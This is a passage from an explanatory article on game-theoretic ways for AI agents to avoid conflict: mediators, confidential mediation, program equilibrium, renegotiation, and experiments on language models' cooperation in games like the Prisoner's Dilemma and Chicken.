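Mediation therefore recovered most of what the models lost by defecting. Without a mechanism, selection made outcomes slightly worse because it removed the few models that still cooperated, but with mediation it favoured models that delegated. This is encouraging if you worry that cooperation between AI agents will disappear as competition makes them better at pursuing their own interests.

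Scores with mediation varied widely between models. Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, Qwen3-30B 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. The two weakest models often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which Tewolde and colleagues say is why contracts did better before selection. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the dominant choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

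Most of the gap between mediation and contracts comes from the public goods game. Rescaling the published results game by game gives 0.47 for mediation and 0.88 for contracts in that game, but 0.83 and 0.84 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, mediation is slightly ahead. The public goods game is the only one with three players. If a mediator contributes for two of them, they get 1 each, no more than if nobody had contributed, while the player who did not delegate gets 2. A sensible plan therefore has the mediator contribute only when all three delegate, so cooperation ends if even one model does not delegate.

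The models were reasonably good at designing mediators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, delegation by everyone was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed plans. The rate was about 22% lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals were likely to fail in both of these games, Qwen3-30B's in the Traveler's Dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game. The vote compensated for many bad proposals, because the group often needed only one good design.

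Tewolde and colleagues ran a stag hunt only as a baseline, but it is the more relevant test for an operator who can't tell miscoordination from conflict. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hare is safer for anyone who doubts the other. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, so the difficulty is coordinating on the better one. Out of a possible 5 points, the models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.71 with mediation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only 3.53 each with contracts, about what they got without a mechanism, but both scored above 4.6 with mediation. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

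This is the best evidence so far that one type of remedy can help language models with both kinds of failure, but it doesn't show that a single plan can. The models saw the payoffs before they designed their mediators, so they always knew the cause of the failure. The stag hunt also rewards agents for choosing the same action, whereas the shared-job game rewards them for choosing different ones. *CoopEval*'s mediators had to take one fixed action for all delegators, so they couldn't carry out Plan 1 or Plan 2. In the shared-job game, any mediator of this type would give two delegators a payoff of 0.

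### When nobody else delegates

Even with a good plan, all the agents refusing to delegate can be an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this about every mechanism they tested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one agent refuses and claims, the other gains nothing by delegating alone. The agents therefore have to coordinate on using the mediator first, which is a drawback in a remedy that should also work when they are bad at coordinating.

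How serious this is depends on what happens to a lone delegator. Under the mutual-yield plan and Plan 1, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses nothing by delegating alone, so even a small chance that the other will delegate makes delegating worthwhile. Plan 2 is riskier because its coin flip gives a lone delegator facing a claimer 0.5 on average instead of 1. An agent should therefore delegate only if it thinks the other is at least 52% likely to delegate too. In the shared-job game and Chicken, a lone delegator under Plan 2 loses nothing on average against an agent that plays the usual unaided mixture, because every action then has the same expected payoff.

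McAleer and colleagues provide evidence that this matters to agents that learn. They compared their Pareto mediator with one that uses delegators to punish anyone who refuses to delegate, however much this harms the delegators. In Cleanup, a simulated world where two agents must clean a river to keep apples growing, agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time but never to the punishing one. An agent that tried the punishing mediator was usually the only one delegating, and both agents then got low rewards. Delegating to the Pareto mediator is weakly dominant with two players, but not always with more, because an agent may do better by staying out and benefiting from what the delegators do.

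For larger groups, Ivanov and colleagues suggest making delegation worthwhile even before every agent has joined. Their mediator learns a plan for partial groups as well as for the full group, so agents can gradually discover the benefits of delegating. But if a partial group cooperates too much, other agents have an incentive to stay out, so the mediator needed its second constraint.

The Pareto mediator offers a simple fix for Plan 2's weakness. Each delegator could submit a fallback action, which the mediator would use if the other agent refused to delegate. A lone delegator would then do exactly as well as if it had acted for itself. If the fallbacks match unaided play, an agent that refuses alone can expect 2 in the shared-job game, 4.67 in Chicken and 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which in each case is less than it gets under Plan 2 when both delegate. An agent therefore has a reason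 to delegate if there is any chance that the other will.

The agents also need to choose the same mediator. Tewolde and colleagues had their models vote for one because offering several similar mediators would have created a severe coordination problem. Suppose two vendors each install a Plan 1 mediator on the test server, and each agent delegates to a different one. Each mediator sees only one delegator and claims on its behalf, so the two jobs collide again. With fallback actions, the agents would be no worse off than with no mediator.

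## Confidential mediators in disputes over private information

The agents in the three running games know each other's payoffs, and only the operator doesn't know them. But agents can also come into conflict because each knows something the other doesn't. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) presents a simple model of this. Two sides dispute a resource of size 1. Each is either strong or weak, and knows its own type but not the other's. They can agree on a split or fight. Fighting shrinks the resource, in this example to 0.7. Equally matched sides then get 0.35 each, while a strong side takes the whole 0.7 from a weak one. The model is about wars, but the two sides could also be agents that dispute server time and can delay each other's jobs.

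Fighting is always wasteful. Equally matched sides could get 0.5 each by not fighting. A split of 0.7 to 0.3 would give a strong side as much as it gets by beating a weak one, and would leave the weak side with something. But neither side knows whether the other is strong. If each has an even chance of being strong, a strong side expects (0.7 + 0.35)/2 = 0.525 from fighting, so it refuses an equal split. A weak side expects 0.175 from fighting and would accept an equal split, but it might get more by pretending to be strong.

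An operator who could fine each side 0.03 for fighting could end the dispute. A strong side would then expect 0.495 from fighting, so everyone would accept an equal split. A confidential mediator is for disputes where nobody can impose such a fine. It takes a private report from each side and recommends a split without passing the reports on. It has no money or information of its own. It also can't stop a side from rejecting its recommendation and fighting, unlike a mediator that acts for the agents who delegate to it.

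### How hiding weakness makes peace more likely

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) gives the plan that makes peace most likely for these numbers. The mediator publishes this plan before the two sides report.

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak side with probability 5/8, and otherwise an equal split |
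| Both strong | Recommends an equal split with probability 1/2, and otherwise refuses to mediate, so they fight |

If both sides report honestly and accept every recommendation, they fight only when both are strong and the mediator refuses to mediate. This happens one time in eight, so the chance of peace is 87.5%.

A weak side has no reason to lie under this plan. If it reports honestly, it gets 0.5 against another weak side and an average of 0.375 against a strong one, for an overall average of 0.4375. If it claims to be strong, it expects 0.625 against a weak side but only 0.25 against a strong one, because half of the time the mediator refuses and the weak side loses the fight. The overall average is again 0.4375. The refusals cause all the fights under this plan, but without them lying would bring 0.5625 and weak sides would do it.

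A strong side must also be willing to accept an equal split when the mediator recommends one. It can't tell from the recommendation whether its opponent is strong or weak. Two strong sides get this recommendation half the time and a mixed pair gets it 3/8 of the time, so the opponent is strong with probability 4/7. Fighting would bring 4/7 × 0.35 + 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.5, exactly as much as accepting. If the strong side knew its opponent was weak, it would fight rather than accept an equal split. A recommendation of 0.7 for the strong side reveals that its opponent is weak, but the strong side has nothing to gain from fighting because that would also bring 0.7.

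This depends on the mediator keeping its promise to refuse. When both sides report that they are strong, a mediator that wants peace has a reason to break the promise, because if it told them the truth, both would accept 0.5 rather than fight for 0.35. If weak sides expect this, they will lie. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator that can't commit to quitting may be no better than direct talk. A program can probably keep such a promise more easily than a diplomat, if the agents can verify which program is running.

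Hörner and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, the best mediator achieves the same chance of peace as the best arbitrator, whose decisions are binding. With the same numbers, the best arbitrator would give the strong side 0.625 and the weak side 0.375 when a strong side faces a weak one, and would treat equally matched sides exactly as the mediator does. A mediator can't recommend 0.625, because the strong side would infer that its opponent was weak and fight for 0.7. It can instead recommend 0.7 with probability 5/8 and 0.5 with probability 3/8, which also gives the strong side an average of 0.625.

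This doesn't carry over to the running games, where the agents have nothing to report. A confidential mediator there is just a correlation device, which can't stop agents from claiming in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an operator mistakes a Prisoner's Dilemma for a dispute over private information and installs a confidential mediator, the agents will have as much reason to claim as before.

### When the mediator beats direct talk

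The two sides could also tell each other their types and use a public coin to decide whether to fight. Without a mediator, though, a strong side that learns its opponent is weak will insist on 0.7. This gives weak sides more reason to lie, so two strong sides have to fight more often to deter lying. With the numbers above, they fight 80% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers the best chance of peace from honest direct talk to 80%. Hörner and colleagues show that equilibria in which some sides lie can't match the mediator either, at least when the sides talk for one or two rounds.

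The mediator's advantage is limited to certain parameters. Let θ be what remains of the resource after a fight and *q* the chance that a side is strong. If θ is at least 2/3, the mediator does strictly better than direct talk when

2θ − 1 < *q* < (2θ − 1)/θ.

For θ = 0.7, this means that each side's chance of being strong is between 40% and about 57%. Above that range, a strong side is so likely to face another strong side that it accepts an equal split without a mediator. Below it, a strong side offered an equal split would reject it, thinking its opponent too likely to be weak, so the mediator can't help by hiding information and direct talk works just as well.

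If fighting destroys more than a third of the resource, mediation beats direct talk at any *q* below the upper limit. The mediator sometimes recommends an unequal split even when both sides are weak, so that a strong side can't pose as weak, discover that its opponent is weak, and then attack.

Having fewer strong sides doesn't necessarily make peace more likely. With *q* = 1/3 and θ = 0.7, a weak side will probably meet another weak side, so pretending to be strong is very tempting. To deter this, the mediator must refuse whenever both sides report being strong, and a quarter of the time when their reports differ. These refusals lower the highest achievable chance of peace to 78%.

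A mediator's plan is a communication equilibrium if every agent does best by reporting honestly and following its recommendation, assuming that the others do too. Zhang and Sandholm show in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* that an algorithm can find the best such plan in time polynomial in the size of the game, even when the game has many successive moves. Finding the best correlation device for such games is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The mediator's problem is easier because a mediator can receive reports and remember them. Finding the best plan is faster still if agents can stay silent but can't lie, as when someone checks their claims of strength.

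### When the secret is the cost of fighting

*When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about mediators. In its model, each side knows how likely it is to win but not how costly the other side would find a fight.

Suppose one country has a 40% chance of winning a war over a resource of size 1, and war would cost it 0.1. War would cost its opponent either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only the opponent knows which. The first country makes a single demand, which the opponent can accept or answer with war. Both types of opponent would accept a demand for 0.5, but only the high-cost type would accept a demand for 0.9. The first country still does better demanding 0.9, because it gets 0.9 half of the time and 0.3 from war the other half, an average of 0.6. So there is a 50% chance of war.

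The opponent could announce its cost, but a high-cost opponent would claim that its cost was low in order to face the smaller demand. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator whose advice affects the demand. If the advice doesn't affect the demand, the opponent has no reason to lie, but its honesty doesn't change the demand either.

Fey and Ramsay extend this to a wide class of bargaining games. They prove that the two sides can reach any outcome by talking directly that they can reach with a mediator. The mediator can have any bias and exchange any number of private messages. The theorem assumes that either side can always choose to fight, that the mediator learns only what the sides tell it, and that each side's secret concerns only its own cost.

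Hörner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Fey and Ramsay's assumption that each side already knows what it would get from a fight, which leaves a mediator no uncertainty to use. In Hörner and colleagues' model, a strong side needs to know its opponent's type to work out what it would get, so a mediator can keep it negotiating by leaving it unsure of that type.

The operator may therefore also be unable to tell from the record what kind of information the agents were hiding. A log of rejected offers followed by a fight looks the same whether they were hiding their strength or their costs. Even if the operator correctly identifies private information as the cause of the conflict, they can't tell from that alone whether a confidential mediator can help.

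Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on international disputes between 1937 and 1985, in which an earlier study had found mediation effective. When they separated mediators who only carried information from those who did more, the first group had no significant effect on whether disputes ended. This is consistent with their theorem but isn't a clean test of it, because the comparison sorts disputes by what the mediator did, not by whether the two sides were hiding strength or costs. The theorem doesn't cover mediators with their own source of information. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, who in 1990 showed Indian and Pakistani leaders evidence from US intelligence and war games about what a war would bring.

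A mediator can help even when each side's secret directly affects only its own payoff. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) shows this for firms that set prices, though these firms don't have the option of starting a fight. If the secret is a firm's production cost, no mediator can improve on silence. A high-cost firm wants to charge more, but it gains less when its rivals charge more, because it earns less on each sale. If the secret is the demand for the firm's product, a mediator can help, provided that the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. A firm that reports low demand can expect lower prices from its rivals, but the mediator sometimes makes up for this by revealing that every firm reported low demand.

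### The best plan in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the model on 144 people, mostly undergraduates, in 12 sessions of 12. The resource was worth 100 points and shrank to 70 in a fight. Each subject's chance of being strong in any round was one in two in half of the sessions and one in three in the rest. After ten practice rounds without communication, every subject played 20 rounds of direct talk, 20 with a computer mediator and 20 with a human mediator, against changing opponents. Subjects could stay silent instead of reporting a type.

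The computer followed the best plan, which remained displayed on a screen at the front of the room. The human mediators were other subjects. They had no set plan and earned the most when both sides accepted a recommendation.

| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best plan in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of strength: weak subjects who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
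| Even chance of strength: peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| One-in-three chance: weak subjects who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| One-in-three chance: peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

Confidentiality clearly made weak subjects more honest, as the theory predicts. But peace was no more frequent with the computer than with direct talk, and significantly less frequent with human mediators. The human mediators were also reluctant to refuse. When subjects had an even chance of being strong, the mediators refused 36% of the time if both subjects reported being strong, compared with 50% under the best plan.

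When the computer mediated and subjects were equally likely to be strong or weak, the extra fights had two main causes. Weak subjects who claimed to be strong triggered more refusals. Strong subjects who had reported honestly also rejected more than a third of the equal splits the computer recommended, though the plan works only if they accept all of them.

### Why the best plan broke down

Casella and colleagues give three explanations. One is that the same published plan has many equilibria, which differ greatly in how often the sides are honest and how often they make peace. Even if everybody is honest, there is a second equilibrium in which strong sides reject every equal split. If a strong side expects other strong sides to reject, its own answer matters only when its opponent is weak, and then it would rather fight. If each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, the chance of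 peace in this equilibrium is only about 56%.

Their most important explanation is that the best equilibrium breaks down with even slight dishonesty. Suppose 10% of weak sides claim to be strong. When the mediator recommends an equal split to a strong side, the chance that its opponent is weak rises from 42.9% to 43.7%, and the expected payoff from fighting rises from 0.500 to 0.503. Accepting and fighting previously had equal expected payoffs, so even this small increase makes fighting better. Strong sides should therefore reject every equal split, and peace becomes much less likely.

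This plan is fragile for the same reason as the best device for Chicken, but it leaves no margin in either the weak sides' incentive to tell the truth or the strong sides' incentive to accept equal splits. If the true chance that a side is strong is 49% instead of 50%, and both sides know it, weak sides gain by lying and strong sides gain by rejecting equal splits.

Casella and colleagues also found that subjects could cause a lot of conflict while losing very little themselves. When each side had an even chance of being strong, 93% of strong subjects and 64% of weak ones lost less than 5% by not choosing their best strategy. Under the plan as designed, a strong side that rejects an equal split loses nothing on average, while its opponent's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A strong side expects 0.525 whether it uses the mediator or simply fights, so all of the gains from peace go to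 weak sides.

This last problem helps explain why the computer did badly even when the chance of strength was one in three. The computer withholds no information under the plan for that case, so slight dishonesty doesn't make honest strong sides reject their recommendations. But a strong subject could also report weakness, reject whatever the computer recommended and expect the same payoff as from reporting honestly. About 30% of strong subjects did not report their strength, and most of those who were then recommended an equal split rejected it.

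When subjects had an even chance of being strong, strong subjects were more willing to accept equal splits than the theory predicts, given that some weak subjects were lying. The low cost of mistakes explains this better than risk aversion does, since subjects who accepted equal splits more often tended to make fewer cautious demands in the practice rounds.

Casella and colleagues suggest changing the plan so that each side does strictly better by being honest and accepting the recommendation. The table compares the best plan, a plan that hides nothing, and a compromise between the two, assuming each side has an even chance of being strong. In the last column, strong sides report honestly but reject equal splits if they would get more by fighting, and weak sides accept whatever the mediator recommends.

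| Plan | Chance that a mixed pair gets an equal split | Chance that two strong sides get an equal split | Peace if everyone is honest | Peace if 40% of weak sides lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in theory | 37.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 42% |
| Compromise | 20% | 30% | 82.5% | 46% |
| Nothing hidden | 0% | 20% | 80% | 61% |

The ranking reverses when 40% of weak sides lie, which is close to the rate in the experiment. The compromise keeps strong sides willing to accept equal splits if at most 25% of weak sides lie, and the plan that hides nothing does so up to 75%, provided that strong sides expect each other to accept. Giving up 7.5 percentage points of peace in theory therefore gives much more protection against lying. The operator also gives up the mediator's theoretical advantage, because the sides could achieve the same 80% by talking directly and using a public coin.

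A remedy that is optimal for the correct diagnosis can still fail if agents are slightly dishonest or slightly different from what the operator assumed, because the optimum has no margin for error. Even an operator who is sure that agents are fighting because their strengths are hidden should prefer a plan with some margin, unless there is good evidence that nearly all of them will report honestly.

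That evidence would have to come from the particular models involved, because they respond to information very differently. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) had language models trade and bargain, and varied how much each agent knew about the others' private values. In auctions, revealing exact values instead of only their ranking led agents to demand better prices, and many profitable trades fell through. Claude Opus 5.5 agents went from 95% of the possible gains to 64%, and Grok 4.7 agents from 97% to 62%. But when two agents exchanged goods, exact values raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72% to 86%. These results support keeping some information confidential, at least for some models. But the experimenters supplied the true values, so the results don't show whether the agents would have reported them honestly to a mediator.

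## Mutual transparency: letting agents inspect each other

Mutual transparency lets agents inspect each other directly, without a third party, whereas a confidential mediator helps by keeping information hidden. An agent might see a private fact about another agent, such as its strength in a dispute, or the other's decision procedure, by reading its source code or simulating it, or only a score for how similar the two agents are. Whether this helps depends heavily on the game.

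### Programs that read each other

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) treats a computer program as both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses the player's action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

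On the test server, Tennenholtz's best-known program would be "yield if your program equals mine, otherwise claim". If both agents submit this copy-check program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the files match, so both yield and each gets 6. If one agent submits anything else, the other's copy-check program claims, and the first agent gets at most 1. Unlike an agent that has received a recommendation, an agent here can't claim without changing its program, and the other program reacts to the change.

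| | Shared job | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both submit the copy-check program | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Best payoff from submitting another program alone | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The program also works in Chicken, but in the shared-job game both copies yield and neither runs the job. Rewriting the rule doesn't help much, because identical deterministic programs need a serial number or a random draw to choose different actions.

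The agents can make that draw themselves, much as they could flip a public coin by talking. Each program carries a number picked at random from 0 to 100, and two programs count as equal if they match in everything else. The numbers form a circle, with 0 following 100. A program claims if its number is 1 to 50 steps ahead of the other program's number, and otherwise yields unless the two numbers are the same. Such a tie leaves the roles unsettled, but happens only one time in 101. However, an operator who copies one finished file to both agents also copies the number, so they always tie.

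With a shared draw, matching programs can do whatever a minimal mediator would do for two delegators, and a program that finds no match can do what the mediator would do for a lone delegator. Two agents could therefore run Plan 2, the mediator plan that improves on doing nothing in all three games, without trusting a mediator.

The weakness is that the source code must match exactly. If one copy of the mutual-yield program contains an extra blank space, the match fails and the two copies collide. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with programs that use mathematical logic to prove things about each other's behaviour, so they can cooperate even when their source code differs.

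*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a simpler program, which yields with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. Two such programs simulate each other in nested levels until one level yields unconditionally, and every level above it then copies the yield. With a probability of 5%, this takes 20 levels on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always claims against this program gets 7 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.3. It would do better to yield, which gets it 6.

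But imitation is the wrong response in the shared-job game. Oesterheld's program nearly always claims against a program that always claims, and always yields against one that always yields, so the job almost never gets done. A program that did the opposite of its counterpart would complete the job with either of them. But in Chicken it would yield to any program that always claimed, giving that program 7. An agent can't determine whether to imitate its counterpart or do the opposite just by reading it, and an operator who writes the response in advance still needs a diagnosis or a hedge.

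Transparency also leaves many equilibria possible. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz showed that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that independent mixed strategies can, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. That minimum is 2 in the shared-job game and Chicken, and 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. So two agents that always claim in the Prisoner's Dilemma are still in equilibrium, even though each can read the other's code. In Chicken, an equilibrium can give one agent 7 and the other 2.

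### Races to commit

An agent can use that last possibility to make a threat. If its program always claims in Chicken, and the other agent reads the program before choosing, the other agent's best reply is to yield. The committed agent gets 7 and the other gets 2. Each agent wants to be the one that commits, and if both commit before reading the other's program, they collide.

Suppose each agent chooses between a committed program, which always claims, and a flexible one, which yields to committed and flexible programs alike. Two flexible programs get 6 each, and two committed programs get 0 each. When a committed program meets a flexible one, the committed program gets 7 and the flexible one gets 2. These are the payoffs of Chicken again, so the agents face the same problem in choosing programs that they faced in choosing actions.

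The other two games have no such race. In the shared-job game, a visible commitment to claim helps, because the other agent reads it and yields. Both then get 4, so neither has a reason to hurry. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the commitment is useless, because an agent that reads it will claim too.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows that rational agents can fail to coordinate even when their programs can read each other. In its example, two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 reverses these values, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives in to an unconditional demand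 but insists on its own favourite slot against anything else. Given that belief, each principal's best reply is a program that unconditionally demands their own favourite slot. Both submit one, so the assistants choose different slots and the meeting doesn't happen.

Even a little confidence that the other agent will yield can cause the same failure in Chicken. Suppose an agent thinks the other's program either always claims or yields only to programs that always claim. Yielding earns 2 in both cases, while always claiming earns 7 if the other yields and 0 if it doesn't. Always claiming is therefore better whenever the chance that the other will yield is above 2/7, or about 29%.

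One proposed remedy, the protocol in *Boomerang*, is a compulsory delay before commitments bind. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this choice depend on what the others have decided. Two agents that have both announced a claim can at least discover this before their jobs collide. But a delay alone doesn't settle which of them should back down, and in Chicken each would still prefer that the other did.

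### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues let the agents keep their aggressive programs but add a renegotiation step. A renegotiating program contains a default program and first computes what would happen if both defaults played each other. If the result would be wasteful, and the other program also renegotiates, the two search for an outcome that is better for at least one agent and worse for neither. If they don't find one that both accept, they play their defaults.

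The agents may disagree about which improvement to make, which could recreate the original problem. To solve this, each program can accept a set of outcomes that depends on the other's program. In Chicken, agent 1 may be holding out for 7. It can add to its set every outcome that gives agent 2 exactly 2 and itself at least 2. None of these is better for agent 2 than the outcome agent 1 was already demanding, so adding them gives agent 2 no new reason to resist the demand. Agent 2 can do the same in reverse. If neither accepts anything else, the two sets overlap where each agent gets 2.

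The main theorem generalises this argument. Under its assumptions, each agent has a program that it likes at least as much as any alternative, and if both use such programs, each gets at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome (one that leaves no room for a Pareto improvement). Renegotiation also never leaves an agent worse off than the two defaults would have. In the running games, this gives the following guarantees when the default is a collision:

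| | Shared job | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the collision | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest payoff in any efficient outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guaranteed payoff after renegotiation | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The guarantee is strongest in the game of pure miscoordination, where every efficient outcome gives both agents 4. In Chicken, the guarantee removes the worst consequence of incompatible demands but leaves the dispute over who should get more. The agents could get 2 each by tossing a coin for the roles 4/9 of the time and colliding otherwise. Both would do better on average by tossing the coin every time, but an agent that agreed to a fair coin might give up its chance of getting 7. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no guaranteed gain, because in one of the efficient outcomes an agent is exploited and gets 0. Agents that both accept mutual yielding would still get 6, but the theorem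 doesn't ensure that they will accept it.

The programs appeal to an operator without a diagnosis because they calculate improvements from payoffs that the agents know, so the operator doesn't have to know them. In the shared-job game, two outcomes give both agents 4, so the programs must also agree on which one to pick. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that programs need a common rule for choosing among acceptable outcomes. They compare this to settling on a programming language, because nobody loses by adopting the other side's rule. Developers could fix such a rule in advance, but a convention of that kind solves the shared-job game without any transparency.

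The theorem also requires each agent to be certain that other programs won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and that adding the extra outcomes won't make the other agent accept fewer of the outcomes it wants. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such punishment is implausible because the additions give the other agent no reason to punish. They leave open which realistic conditions would break these assumptions. They also assume that the agents know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code perfectly.

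### Showing strength, and refusing to

In the resource dispute, the agents lack this kind of knowledge because neither side knows whether the other is strong. If each can check the other's strength, equally matched sides can split the resource equally. A strong side facing a weak one can take 0.7, the share it could win by fighting, and leave 0.3, so neither side gains by fighting. If they can't check, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak, a confidential mediator does better than open talk.

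Weak sides may prefer the mediator. When strength is checked, a weak side gets 0.5 or 0.3 with equal probability, an average of 0.4, compared with 0.4375 under the mediator's best plan. A strong side averages 0.6 with checking and 0.525 under the mediator's plan. Checking prevents every fight, but it also moves some of the resource from the weak to the strong.

A weak side can't protect itself by staying silent, because strong sides have an incentive to prove their strength and the others will infer that a silent side is weak. Economists call this unraveling. Once some players can prove their private information, players end up acting as if everyone had disclosed everything. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in some equilibria, a player with evidence even does worse than it would if it had no way to disclose it.

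Unraveling also fails in some cases where disclosure would prevent a fight. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country whose army may be strong or weak and has a weak point in one of two places. Its rival can make a sneak attack on either place. If the rival would gain 0.1 by guessing correctly and lose 0.2 by guessing wrong, a blind attack would lose it 0.05 on average, so it won't try one. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also find the weak point, and the rival would then attack it. A strong country may therefore refuse the inspection and end up in a war that the inspection would have prevented.

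DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each player submits a device that reads the other devices and discloses its secret only to those that will disclose in return and carry out an agreed plan. In the example, the country would admit inspectors only if the rival's device ruled out a sneak attack. Otherwise, it would disclose nothing and punish the rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every efficient outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could get while being punished by players who kept their secrets. Players don't need an incentive to tell the truth, because the devices can check what they receive.

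They also implement the idea with programs that simulate each other, building on Oesterheld's. To avoid an endless simulation, the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, which a dishonest player can exploit. If *u* is the highest payoff in the game, the most it can gain is

*u* × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1].

With a highest payoff of 7 and ε at 1%, this is about 0.14.

An agent could also prove its strength without revealing its weak point. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a cryptographic scheme in which someone commits irrevocably to a secret and can later prove statements about it without revealing it. An agent could use this scheme to prove that its file lists enough computing power to win the dispute. The proof covers only the file's contents, so someone would still have to check that the file describes the real agent.

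The same difficulty affects source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that an agent has to show that the code it shares really controls its behaviour, and that sharing the code may expose the secrets it wanted to disclose only conditionally. They suggest putting copies of the agents in a sealed environment, where the copies could inspect each other fully and report only the permitted results. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete everything inside it. In a neural network, a commitment may also be encoded in the parameters in a form that an agent from another developer can't recognise. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that neither the AI systems nor the human institutions of the time could meet.

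### Telling language models that they are similar

A similarity score requires much less disclosure, since neither agent has to reveal its code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* models its effect by assuming that an agent considering a switch to another action expects the other agent to switch too with probability *b*, and otherwise to keep its planned action. If both agents in the running Prisoner's Dilemma plan to yield, switching to Claim gives an agent 1 with probability *b* and 7 otherwise. Once *b* reaches 1/6, the expected payoff from switching is no higher than the 6 it gets if both yield. In Chicken, the threshold is 1/7.

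People disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. Its choice may be good evidence of what a similar agent will do, but doesn't cause that agent's choice, so claiming is still the dominant action in the Prisoner's Dilemma for an agent that counts only what its choice causes. If exact copies accept the reasoning, they choose the best strategy that both can follow, which gives each of them 6 in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the shared-job game, their best strategy is to flip separate coins, which gives each of them 2, the same as they get unaided. So in theory similarity does no harm in any of the three games, provided that the copies don't also share their random numbers.

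In the experiments, nine models faced a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and were told how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. Each model made ten decisions at each level. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of decisions when the similarity score was 80%, but it never cooperated at 100%. GPT-4o randomised throughout. The theoretical threshold for cooperation in this version of the game was 50%. When the researchers raised the benefits of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 10% or 20%, three of the five models they retested almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached 10–30%.

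These responses often did not hold up when the prompt or the game changed. When the prompt described the same scores as differences, Gemma 4 31B stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0%. In a three-player public goods game, only Gemini 3 Flash still cooperated at high rates. A low score can also be dangerous in Chicken, because two agents that each expect the other to back down will collide. Gemma never backed down when told that the other agent was 0% similar, apparently because it expected a completely different agent to back down instead.

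More seriously, most of the models didn't check whether the score meant anything. The researchers told five models that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma generally recognised that it was noise. Even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Anyone who can influence the score could use it to exploit a model that trusts it. GPT-5.4 mini could exploit such a model without lying, since it defects however similar its partner is.

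The researchers computed real similarity scores by comparing the five models' answers on existing benchmarks, then had the models play each other with those scores. Scores from tests of moral judgement or personality recovered about 72% of what the models lose when everyone defects, close to the 70% that *CoopEval* found for mediation with a slightly older set of models. Scores from a test of expert knowledge recovered less than 2%, because the models' answers differed too much. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, the same test recovered about 62%. Because the result depends so much on who does the scoring, similarity on this test seems unlikely to be a reliable measure of how the models will act in a dilemma.

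### Language models that read and write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, test the more demanding kind of transparency. A language model can write a short program to play on its behalf, which other agents can read even though the model itself is not such a program. To check first whether models understand these programs, they had each model read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on both the original code and a version without informative class names, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name. Models did worse on strategies that randomise.

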